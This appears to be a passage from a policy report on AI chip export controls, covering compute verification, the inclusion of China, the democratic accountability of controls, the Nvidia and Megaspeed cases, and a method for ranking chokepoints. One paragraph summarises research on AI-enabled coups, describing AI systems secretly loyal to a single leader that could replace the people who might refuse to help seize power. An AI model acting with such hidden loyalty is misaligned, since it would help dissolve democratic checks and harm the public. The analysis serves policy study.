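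Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start immediately, with people counting chips and installing cameras (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because several small sites can train a model together. Timing a chip's reply to a coded message could also show roughly where it is. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could reply from somewhere else.

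Showing what the chips are doing is harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres should account for their chips' working hours and let inspectors re-run a sample of the work. For example, 100,000 chips running for 30 days provide 72 million chip-hours. If the owner can show that 70 million went to permitted work, the remaining 2 million are fewer than the 2.8 million used to train DeepSeek-V3. Another method is to connect chips in groups of 128, with only slow links outside each group. Each group could run a model that answers users' questions, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a model together.

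Most of the more advanced methods don't exist yet. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. A meter inside each chip that counts its calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work started now, meters would become common between about 2032 and 2034. By then Chinese lithography machines may be good enough to supply large chip factories, which would make the supply chain harder to monitor. An agreement before then would have to rely mainly on people visiting data centres.

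Someone would also have to hold the records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a global registry as part of a system for pausing large training runs. One author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for such a pause. BIS will soon have part of the data, because its new rule requires monthly reports on some exports. But a full registry would reveal where every country keeps its chips, and China is unlikely to give that information to the US government.

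Nuclear inspections offer a compromise between national and international control. Each country keeps accounts of its own nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check them. No AI agency works this way yet, and one that did would become a chokepoint only if countries needed its approval to import chips.

### Whether to include China

A coalition that wants to deny China chips needs the countries that make them. Including China is unnecessary and could give it a veto like the one Russia has in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

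An agreement on restraint can't leave China out. Even with 3 million H100-equivalents, the low estimate, China could carry out 30 training runs at once outside the agreement, each using 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the United States might manage without an agreement for a while if export controls and strong security preserved its lead. But this would be risky because open models closely follow the best closed ones.

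Belfield thinks an agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger over export controls and Western fears of spying. Allies could use the time without China to develop inspection methods. But the longer they write the rules alone, the less reason China has to accept them. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the IAEA, and governments still needed more than a decade to agree on its model for inspections.

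The reward Belfield proposes for joining is also weaker than it was in 2024, because Beijing is now keeping out most H200s. And the United States can't offer China advanced chips in return for accepting inspectors while asking allies to join a coalition that denies China those chips. It would have to offer something else, such as inspections of American data centres, or accept that restraint matters more than denying China chips.

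The denial coalition and the inspection agency should therefore be separate bodies with different members. The agency also needs a voting rule that prevents any one member from blocking an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can request a short-notice inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. A similar rule would let China and the United States both join without giving either a veto. But no state has requested one of these inspections, so nobody knows whether a great power would let the inspectors in.

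## Judging whether the control is democratic

A chokepoint can be in a democracy without voters having much say over its use. A company may decide, as Nvidia did when it stopped shipping licensed H200s to China in November 2026 without explaining why. A president may decide alone, through an agency that answers to him. Or a stronger ally may decide, as Washington has done with some Dutch lithography machines.

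Part of the case for a democratic lead in AI is that democracies would use AI better, which depends on courts, parliaments and voters being able to stop a leader or a company from misusing it. These checks don't change the effect in China of blocking an accelerator, which is the same whoever blocks it.

### Six tests

| Test | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | A law, passed by a legislature, that grants this particular power |
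| Published reasons | An explanation that outsiders can check against the facts |
| Court review | Someone who is able to sue and has a reason to |
| Independence | Officials whom the regulated companies can't steer |
| Allies' consent | Affected governments that agreed and could have refused |
| Limits on purpose | Rules against using the power for other ends, such as raising money |

Passing all six tests doesn't show that a control is sensible, and a sensible control could fail several. Some evidence has to stay secret, and letting a judge or a parliamentary committee read it is a reasonable substitute for publishing it.

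### What ASML gave the Dutch government

The Dutch controls on immersion DUV machines do fairly well on legal basis and purpose. A 2021 EU regulation lets a member state require licences for goods outside the common list, but only to protect public security or human rights. The Dutch government told parliament of its plans in March 2023 and published its rules that June. A company that is refused a licence can challenge the decision in court. But the January 2023 deal with Washington that led to the rules remains unpublished, so Dutch voters can't see what their government promised.

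It is harder to judge whether the Dutch government could have refused. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan's preview of a study based on interviews with former senior American and Dutch officials, examines whether ASML gave the Netherlands bargaining power. There are signs that it did. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers first, which an American official called a "down payment". The Dutch rules came months after the deal, and the government then licensed further shipments. ASML reportedly sent China 21 DUV machines in October 2023 and 16 in November.

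But the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences for the most advanced of these machines in January 2024, after Washington objected to the shipments. The United States had also claimed jurisdiction over some older ASML models in October 2023. That claim lapsed when the Dutch adopted matching controls in September 2024, so the Dutch regained the formal decision by adopting the policy Washington wanted.

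Washington could have applied its foreign direct product rule to ASML from the start. None of the former American officials Dylan interviewed gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for waiting. They mostly cited the value of alliances, and some worried that allies would design American parts out of their products. A Dutch threat to withhold EUV machines wasn't credible because ASML needs American light sources and American-designed chips to build them. Dylan concludes that a smaller country has leverage only if the stronger one can't replace the input, would lose more from a cut-off, and couldn't win by escalating. ASML clearly meets only the first condition.

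Former officials may exaggerate how freely they could have acted, and the preview doesn't give the number of interviews. Still, the Dutch concessions fit the officials' account. ASML seems to have given the Netherlands more time and a chance to be heard, but no veto. The evidence also comes from the Biden administration, which put unusual weight on alliances. The MATCH Act's deadline for allies would be a tougher test. If the Dutch won a lasting exemption from it, Dylan's conclusion would look too pessimistic.

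The result on independence is mixed. Dutch officials and ASML joined calls and negotiated with the Americans together, which helped a small team argue technical points. Yet the size of ASML's sales to China surprised the Dutch government, which had licensed them, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte reportedly reprimanded the company's chief executive. Because the United States claimed jurisdiction, Dutch ministers could also tell Beijing that Washington had forced them, which was useful diplomatically but made it harder for Dutch voters to know whom to hold responsible.

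### A price on export licences

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. The Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee in connection with a licence application. A White House spokesperson said the deal's legality was "still being ironed out" (Tom's Hardware, *White House confirms it's still figuring out the legality of revenue sharing*). An official at the Bureau of Industry and Security said the licences themselves didn't mention the payment (Export Compliance Daily, *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, 2025).

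The H200 arrangement of January 2026 is less direct. The chips, made in Taiwan, must go to the United States for testing before they can go to China, and the importer pays a 25% tariff when they arrive in the United States. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses are exempt. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) describes the result as effectively a 25% export fee.

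Congress's own lawyers have three doubts about whether the charge is legal. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) questions whether a power to "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security covers chips that enter the country only because the government requires it. The charge may also break the ban on licence fees and the Constitution's ban on export taxes. In the government's defence, the charge might fall on some chips for domestic use, a company could avoid it by making the chips in America, and courts have often deferred to presidents on tariffs.

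The Congressional Research Service leaves all three questions open. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, is sure the charge is illegal. The long list of exemptions makes Dong's reading more convincing, since the tariff seems likely to apply to few chips other than those bound for China.

A court may never rule on the payments. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's actions from ordinary court review, although Dong argues that judges can still hear constitutional claims and claims that an agency plainly broke a clear prohibition. The companies that pay have little reason to sue, because the government might refuse the licences if they won. Dong thinks rival chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers could sue instead, by showing that the licensed sales hurt them. In the one lawsuit that the Congressional Research Service mentions, two Nvidia shareholders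 asked only for company records. A bill in Congress, H.R. 6875, would block most licences for such chips unless Congress approved them by law.

The charge does worst when judged on its purpose. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in its latest reported quarter, and 25% of that would be $600 million. That is small compared with federal revenue, but it gives the government a reason unrelated to security to approve sales.

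Democrats in Congress make a more serious allegation. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described closed-door testimony by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, in December 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*, Meeks says Trump first demanded half of Nvidia's profits on H200 sales to China, and the administration devised the tariff after Teter objected. Meeks also says Nvidia gave $25 million towards a White House ballroom about a month before the export deal, but he offered no evidence that the gift was a condition of the deal. Mint's *US Democrats probe Nvidia's China chip sales deal with Trump admin* likewise finds no proof that donations influenced the deal. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive maintains that the government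 sets policy and the company's job is to comply.

This kind of influence is hard to establish, even when the timing looks suspicious. KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025) cited unnamed sources who said the White House had shelved limits on the H20 after Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner. One source said the change followed a promise of new Nvidia investment in the United States. But the administration imposed limits later that month.

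### The Megaspeed inquiry

The inquiry into Megaspeed, the Singapore firm that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, raises the question of independence more directly. In August 2025 Teter emailed BIS investigators about the case and told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, had authorised him to contact them. They declined to meet him. The Justice Department later asked BIS to pause its work and took over the case as a criminal investigation. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* gives this account, summarising a New York Times report.

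Some investigators feared the contact could compromise the case because they hadn't ruled out Nvidia as a subject, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*. Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US' probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case* adds that officials told staff to send requests involving Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, a restriction they reportedly placed on no other company.

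Everyone involved denies wrongdoing. The Commerce Department says it followed its regulations, and Kessler reportedly told staff to handle the case by the book. Nvidia says it contacted officials to provide information and seek guidance. Megaspeed says inspections by Nvidia and by American and Malaysian authorities found no violations. Huang testified that he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, though he told senators that smugglers do get computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

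The sequence of events doesn't prove that Nvidia caused the pause. Prosecutors often ask other agencies to stand back from a criminal case. Diplomacy may also explain why BIS took so long to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips* reports Trump's suggestion that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed the listing to avoid a clash with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the Pentagon and the State Department had wanted the listing for months.

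The official account is also incomplete. In a joint statement, the Commerce and Justice departments said that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025 (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*). But Malaysian trade records from that November, cited by Business Today, show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 Nvidia processors. Resellers may have supplied them, in which case the no-sell list did little to keep Nvidia's processors from the company.

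Whatever caused the pause, BIS needs a better rule for such contacts. A company that might become a subject of an inquiry shouldn't be able to approach the investigators with their boss's permission, as may have happened here. BIS could record every contact and give the records to Congress.

Outside scrutiny eventually worked. BIS listed Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, two weeks after the New York Times report and fifteen months after Teter's email. Senators of both parties questioned Huang on 3 December. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who believes Huang put profit ahead of security, asked why "our government let him" do so (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear on 17 December.

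### A rule that BIS didn't write

The November 2026 rule on remote access went out in Kessler's name, but BIS announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff. UA.News reports that Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called it unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from a rule in this way.

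This isn't necessarily unlawful, since the 2018 Act gives its powers to the president. The legal basis for controlling remote access is weaker, because Congress hadn't passed the bill that would have given BIS clear authority over it, as WilmerHale notes. The rule is better explained in public than the 2025 revenue deal was. It runs to 132 pages, and the public has 60 days to comment, although it took effect before anyone could.

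The Treasury went around an office that supporters of strict controls thought too close to Nvidia. They may be glad it did, but another president could use the same method to loosen controls without the agency's experts. The method also makes responsibility harder to trace, because Congress may question Lutnick about a rule that other officials wrote.

### Power inside a democracy

The same control that keeps AI from a foreign autocracy could help someone entrench themselves at home. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out that anyone seizing power has until now needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that did the work of these people would remove this check. The danger is greatest if the systems are loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly, or if only a few people can use the most capable ones.

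Export controls mainly affect who gets AI abroad, so they don't create this danger by themselves. But they give the executive branch power over domestic companies, which depend on its licences for billions of dollars in sales. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models. A government that could do this to a developer it disliked, while sparing one that had donated, would have great power over the industry. A company with far more computing power than its rivals could also become hard for a government to regulate.

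*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes a slower route. Governments that get most of their income from oil often neglect their people because they don't need the people's work or taxes. A state that got most of its income from AI might do the same. The charge on H200s is far too small to have that effect, but it is an early example of a government earning money from AI chip sales that it also regulates.

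One remedy is to spread control among more companies and governments. Critics reasonably reply that this weakens control against autocracies. Suppose that five governments must all refuse to sell, and each independently has a 5% chance of giving in during a given year. The chance that all five keep refusing all year is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, compared with 95% for a single government.

The reply is much weaker against checks by courts and parliaments. A judge can strike down an illegal fee without authorizing any chip sales to China. But these checks can delay a control and reveal it in advance. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the controls on it began, and a long public debate would have given them more time. A legislature could avoid this by letting an urgent control take effect at once and expire after six months unless legislators vote to keep it. Officials could still act without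 warning, but they would have to defend the control afterwards.

### Why a dominant state might limit itself

Such limits can also make a dominant state more powerful. Clayton and colleagues argue that countries that fear coercion build alternatives, even expensive and inferior ones. Each country that leaves a shared system can make it less useful to those that remain, so more of them leave. Everyone may end up poorer, including the dominant state. That state can do better by credibly promising to demand less.

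As a simplified example, suppose that access to American chips is worth 100 to an ally, and that the ally could spend 30 to build an alternative worth 70. If it doesn't build one, the United States can demand up to 100 for access and leave it with nothing. If it does, the United States can demand only the difference in value, 30. After subtracting that and the 30 it spent on building, the ally keeps 40.

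| American policy | Does the ally build? | Ally keeps | United States gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on demands | Yes | 40 | 30 |
| Credible limit of 55 | No | 45 | 55 |

Both sides gain from the limit because the ally doesn't spend 30 on an inferior alternative. Any limit below 60 would persuade the ally not to build one. But once the ally has given up the alternative, the United States would be tempted to demand 100, so the ally has to believe that the United States can't. Clayton and colleagues interpret the World Trade Organization and similar bodies partly as ways of making such promises believable. Domestic courts and legislatures could also make them believable by preventing a president from inventing new charges or claiming new powers at will.

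The American officials who worried that allies would redesign products to avoid American parts had this process in mind. The effect should be strongest on countries that still have a choice, such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Singapore. China has less reason to believe an American promise and has already decided to replace American chips, so American self-restraint would probably do little to slow its efforts.

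## Ranking the points and revising the list

A government can't put the same effort into every chokepoint. Licensing officers and inspectors have limited time, and each new control uses up some goodwill among allies. The government therefore needs a short list and a way to notice when an item no longer belongs on it.

### Ruling candidates out before scoring them

Adding up a candidate's ratings on several tests can hide a fatal failure on one of them. Suppose an analyst rates published model weights out of five on each test. Dependence gets 4 because Chinese developers would find the best American ones very useful. Affordability gets 5 because companies give the weights away and would lose little revenue from a ban. Durability gets only 1 because nobody can keep a published file from China. The total is 10 out of 15, the same as high-bandwidth memory gets in the table below, even though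 the control would fail.

If the aim is denial, the analyst should score only the candidates that someone can withhold. If the aim is secure supply, the analyst should first ask whether a hostile state could stop the input from reaching democracies. EUV machines, for example, are very hard to replace, but the Netherlands is very unlikely to cut off its allies.

Each remaining candidate gets three scores from 1 to 5. Dependence is how much buyers would lose over the next five years without the input. Durability is how long they would need to replace it, where 1 means about a year, 3 means until about 2030, and 5 means until the late 2030s. Affordability is higher when the policy costs less. When the goal is denial, the buyers are Chinese and the policy is a control. When the goal is secure supply, the buyers are in democracies and the policy is a second source or a stockpile.

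### Ten candidates, two aims

The scores below are illustrative judgments that draw on the evidence for each candidate, but another analyst could reasonably choose different ones. Each set gives dependence, durability and affordability, in that order.

| Candidate | Slowing China's AI | Total | Total, durability tripled | Securing supply | Total | Total, durability tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
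| EUV machines | 4, 5, 5 | 14 | 24 | Out | – | – |
| Leading-edge fabrication | 5, 4, 3 | 12 | 20 | 5, 5, 1 | 11 | 21 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4, 2, 4 | 10 | 14 | Out | – | – |
| Remote access | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 15 | Out | – | – |
| Process engineers | 2, 4, 2 | 8 | 16 | 3, 3, 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Immersion machines | 2, 4, 1 | 7 | 15 | Out | – | – |
| Design software | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 10 | Out | – | – |
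| Gallium refining | Out | – | – | 4, 3, 5 | 12 | 18 |
| Published model weights | Out | – | – | 2, 1, 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Standards bodies | Out | – | – | Out | – | – |

Gallium can't be used against China, which makes almost all of it, but it ranks first for secure supply because a second source would be cheap. EUV machines rank first for denial but have no place on the supply list. Process engineers barely qualify for denial, because trade-secret law and licence rules can keep only some of them from working for Chinese employers. They matter for supply because a blockade of Taiwan would cut off new foreign plants from TSMC's experienced staff.

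The columns with durability tripled are for a government that cares most about the 2030s. EUV machines and fabrication keep the top two places for slowing China, but memory falls from third to sixth. If durability counts *w* times as much as each of the other scores, the totals are:

memory = 8 + 2*w*

remote access = 6 + 3*w*

process engineers = 4 + 4*w*

All three score 12 when *w* is 2, so memory stays third only if durability counts for less than double. For secure supply, fabrication ranks above gallium once *w* exceeds 1.5.

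A government could act on the top two with some confidence. It should give little weight to the order of the next four, because changing one score by a single point could create a tie. The National Academies ran a similar check in their 1991 example, replacing precise estimates of each control's cost with three broad categories. The top two items still deserved control and the bottom one still didn't, but the two in between needed another look.

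Scoring each item separately also ignores how controls affect one another. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a CSET brief, Khan (2021) instead arranged the options in a sequence. Governments would start by controlling chipmaking equipment and materials, then turn to design software and licensed chip designs if that failed. If either step kept China dependent on imported chips, they would restrict chips for dangerous uses. He noted that a Chinese factory without lithography machines has no reason to buy the other machines for the same production line. Controlling those as well is mainly insurance in case China learns to make its own lithography machines.

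### How CSET's lists have held up

CSET's early lists are old enough to check against later events. The main chokepoints on Khan's list were lithography and other chipmaking equipment, photoresists, photomasks, mask-making tools, design software, licensed chip designs and advanced factories. He also proposed controls on large purchases of cloud computing, almost six years before BIS's rule on remote access.

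The technical ranking has held up well. Lithography is still the hardest equipment for China to replace. Khan thought China's best prospects were in other chipmaking tools, which is where its companies have since gained the most. He also estimated that China wouldn't have commercial EUV machines until at least 2031, and that forecast looks likely to hold.

Chinese plans were much too optimistic. Khan reported in January 2021 that the lithography company SMEE expected to introduce a 28-nanometre immersion machine soon. In 2026 the first few Chinese immersion machines were still going to factories for testing, about five years behind that timetable.

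CSET underestimated China in some of its forecasts. In 2019 it predicted that without advanced foreign equipment, China's factories would eventually be limited to 90-nanometre chips. Nobody has tested this properly, because foreign companies kept selling China most of the equipment. But the Chinese machines now in testing reportedly print 28-nanometre-class features, so the factories could probably do better than 90 nanometres. Khan also expected the ban on EUV to hold China at 7 nanometres, but SMIC now has a 5-nanometre process, though with very poor yields.

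Khan's larger mistakes were about how companies and the Chinese government would behave. He thought there was little risk of companies diverting machines to forbidden factories, because it had never happened in China. Huawei has since used affiliated companies to get lithography machines. He also thought that if democracies controlled all the important equipment at once, China might balk at the expense and go back to importing chips. Democracies never controlled quite all of it, but China responded to the controls they did impose by spending more, and it has kept out most of the H200s that the United States was willing to license.

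His main list also left out high-bandwidth memory, which became important enough for BIS to restrict in 2024. An analyst using a list from 2021 would have missed it.

### China's list of 35

Chinese sources disagree about how many of the 35 technologies on the 2018 *Science and Technology Daily* list China can now make. CGTN's *The Art of Governance* (2026), a programme from the Chinese state broadcaster, claims "fundamental breakthroughs" in 32. *China's self-sufficiency in 35 critical "stranglehold" technologies* (Zhang, 2025) translates a Chinese article that found full or partial progress in 60–70% of them by May 2025.

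The lower figure is more believable, but the article overstates SMEE's progress and understates SMIC's. It says SMEE has already delivered 28-nanometre immersion machines, and it describes SMIC's 7-nanometre production as a trial, although SMIC was selling such chips by 2022. Makers of ballpoint pens also found that a breakthrough isn't the same as a replacement.

It is more useful to know which imports China has replaced than how many. According to the article, China has largely replaced imports of lidar (the laser sensors used in self-driving cars), heavy gas turbines and special steel for aircraft landing gear. It still depends on foreign suppliers for EUV machines, wafer-polishing tools and over 90% of its high-end scientific instruments. After eight years, it has only partly replaced foreign lithography and chips, the first two entries on the 2018 list. The newspaper was right about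 where China was most dependent, but a government that expected all 35 dependencies to last equally long would have been wrong about most of them.

### Do controls speed up replacement?

The best evidence comes from a much older export control. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of 59 categories of goods with possible military uses. It had planned to restrict 77, but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only goods in the 18 dropped categories.

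The control reduced trade. The affected firms' imports of the restricted goods fell by about 90% from the United States and by 55% worldwide, so other countries didn't fill the gap. But the firms also spent 49% more on research and development and applied for 41% more patents. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their related patent applications.

The two groups of goods differed because officials had considered military value and foreign availability when deciding which to drop. And a patent shows that a firm tried something, but it doesn't show that the result could replace an import.

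Studies of the Entity List give mixed results. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that being put on the list raised the research intensity of publicly traded Chinese manufacturers by about 17% in the following year. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched sanctioned firms with similar ones between 2015 and 2022 and found no increase in research spending or intensity. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found that 182 sanctioned firms produced fewer and less valuable patents than comparable firms. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors.

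Part of the disagreement may come from what "intensity" measures. It usually means research spending as a share of revenue, so it can rise just because revenue falls. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that listing cuts a firm's revenue by 58% and its workforce by 33%, though it doesn't usually put the firm out of business. If a firm's revenue fell by 58% while its research intensity rose by 17%, its research spending would fall by about half. This calculation only illustrates the problem with the measure, because the two figures come from studies of different firms.

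The evidence on the targets' suppliers is more consistent. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, used data on who sells to whom and found that targeted Chinese firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones. Foreign suppliers outside the controls also sold more. The American suppliers lost $130 billion in market value and hadn't made up for the lost customers three years later. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the fields that sanctioned technologies build on.

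CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints* notes a preference for trusted foreign suppliers. A control overrides this preference, so it can weaken its target while helping the companies that may eventually replace the import.

Suppose China would need ten years to replace an input at its normal pace, and a control raises its annual research spending by 49%. If progress depended only on spending, replacement would take 10 / 1.49, or about 6.7 years. A government that wanted to deny China the input for five years would still succeed, but one that wanted to keep China buying would lose its customer more than three years early. The real effect is probably smaller for lithography, where experience takes time to build, but analysts should assume some acceleration when they score durability.

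### Was China going to do it anyway?

Supporters of controls reply that China was already trying to replace these imports. Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* puts China's national chip funds at $22 billion in 2014, $29 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024. The first fund came eight years before the main American chip controls. USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, finds that China met or exceeded many targets in Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that also predates those controls.

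CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compares chipmaking equipment with the machines that make solar cells. The United States never restricted exports of the solar machines, but selling them freely didn't keep China dependent, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the machines. CSIS thinks China has made less progress with chipmaking equipment mainly because it is much more complex. Another CSIS report, described in Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024), argues that if China could buy American nuclear submarines, it would take them apart and copy them as fast as it could.

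This reply works well against the claim that controls created China's ambition, but less well against the claim that they sped it up. A national policy of self-reliance should affect both groups of firms in the 2007 study, so it can't easily explain the difference between them unless Beijing favoured the restricted goods. The increase in innovation also came mostly from firms the state didn't own. The policy may itself be partly a response to older controls. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* notes that in the early 2000s American officials talked of keeping China "two generations behind" in computer chips, which encouraged it to build its own industry.

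In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Castro (2026), who runs ITIF, a think tank with some corporate funding, argues that controls pushed Chinese developers from Nvidia to Huawei. But he also reports that Chinese agencies and industry groups often oppose returning to American suppliers when Washington relaxes its rules. Lifting the controls now might therefore not reverse the shift, whatever started it.

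In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (CSIS, September 2026), Wessner concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. He wants targeted restrictions alongside sustained investment in American innovation. This fits the evidence better than either extreme. A delay is valuable only if the government that gains it has a plan for using the time.

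### What should trigger a review

Governments should decide in advance what would make them reconsider an item. One trigger is usable supply from outside the control exceeding about 10% of the target's market. If the main supplier has the other 90%, losing it multiplies a buyer's costs by only 1.78 when the elasticity of substitution is 5, but by 10 when it is 2. Passing 10% should therefore start a review rather than automatically end the control.

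Analysts should apply this test to narrow product categories. Chinese suppliers sell no EUV machines, whatever their share of all chipmaking tools sold in China, and CXMT's share of ordinary DRAM is weak evidence of its position in HBM.

A working prototype is an earlier warning that a chokepoint may be weakening. China's EUV prototype is far from commercial production, so the control remains useful for now. The right response is to check which imported parts the prototype needs and whether anyone is restricting them.

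The hardest change to notice is a new method that avoids the input altogether, because market shares may not show it. SMIC, for example, used multi-patterning to produce 7-nanometre chips without EUV. LogicFolding, a chip technology that Huawei presented in May 2026, may be another such method. According to Defence24, it doesn't rely only on making transistors smaller. If it worked well in large-scale production, EUV machines would deserve a lower score for dependence.

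Better training methods could also make chips a weaker chokepoint. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, says that efficiency and computing power "aren't substitutes at the frontier". If he is right, DeepSeek's savings reduced the value of chip controls but did not eliminate it. A frontier model trained with a small fraction of the usual computing power would be a reason to reconsider this conclusion.

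After a review, the government might narrow the control, move it to parts or materials, or drop it. Khan's rule was that all producing countries should apply a control together, and only to items China can't make itself. That rule is too strict if Chinese output is tiny or unreliable, but it makes whoever wants to keep the control justify it.

### Signs of a bad list

One warning sign is that the list only grows. Cao and colleagues count 3 Chinese firms on the Entity List in 1997 and 345 in 2022. Some growth is expected, because a sanctioned company can set up new subsidiaries that officials then have to add. But if nothing ever comes off, officials probably aren't checking whether old entries still serve a purpose, and each new entry makes enforcement harder. China may face the same problem, since Trivium China reported in March 2026 that the country's new five-year plan calls for a national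 list of critical and emerging technologies.

The other sign is that no item has a stated purpose. Without one, nobody can say whether a control has worked or failed, and the control becomes easy to trade away. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes an older practice in which the United States adjusted controls only when an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed. In 2025 Washington lifted its restriction on design software in exchange for rare earths. The exchange may have been a good bargain, but it had little to do with whether China should have the software.

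A useful entry can be short. The entry for high-bandwidth memory might say that the control is meant to limit how many accelerators Huawei can make, and that it is expected to last until about 2028. It would schedule a review for the end of 2027, or earlier if CXMT reached a 50% yield and sold HBM3E to several designers. It would also name the official who must explain to the legislature why the control should continue.
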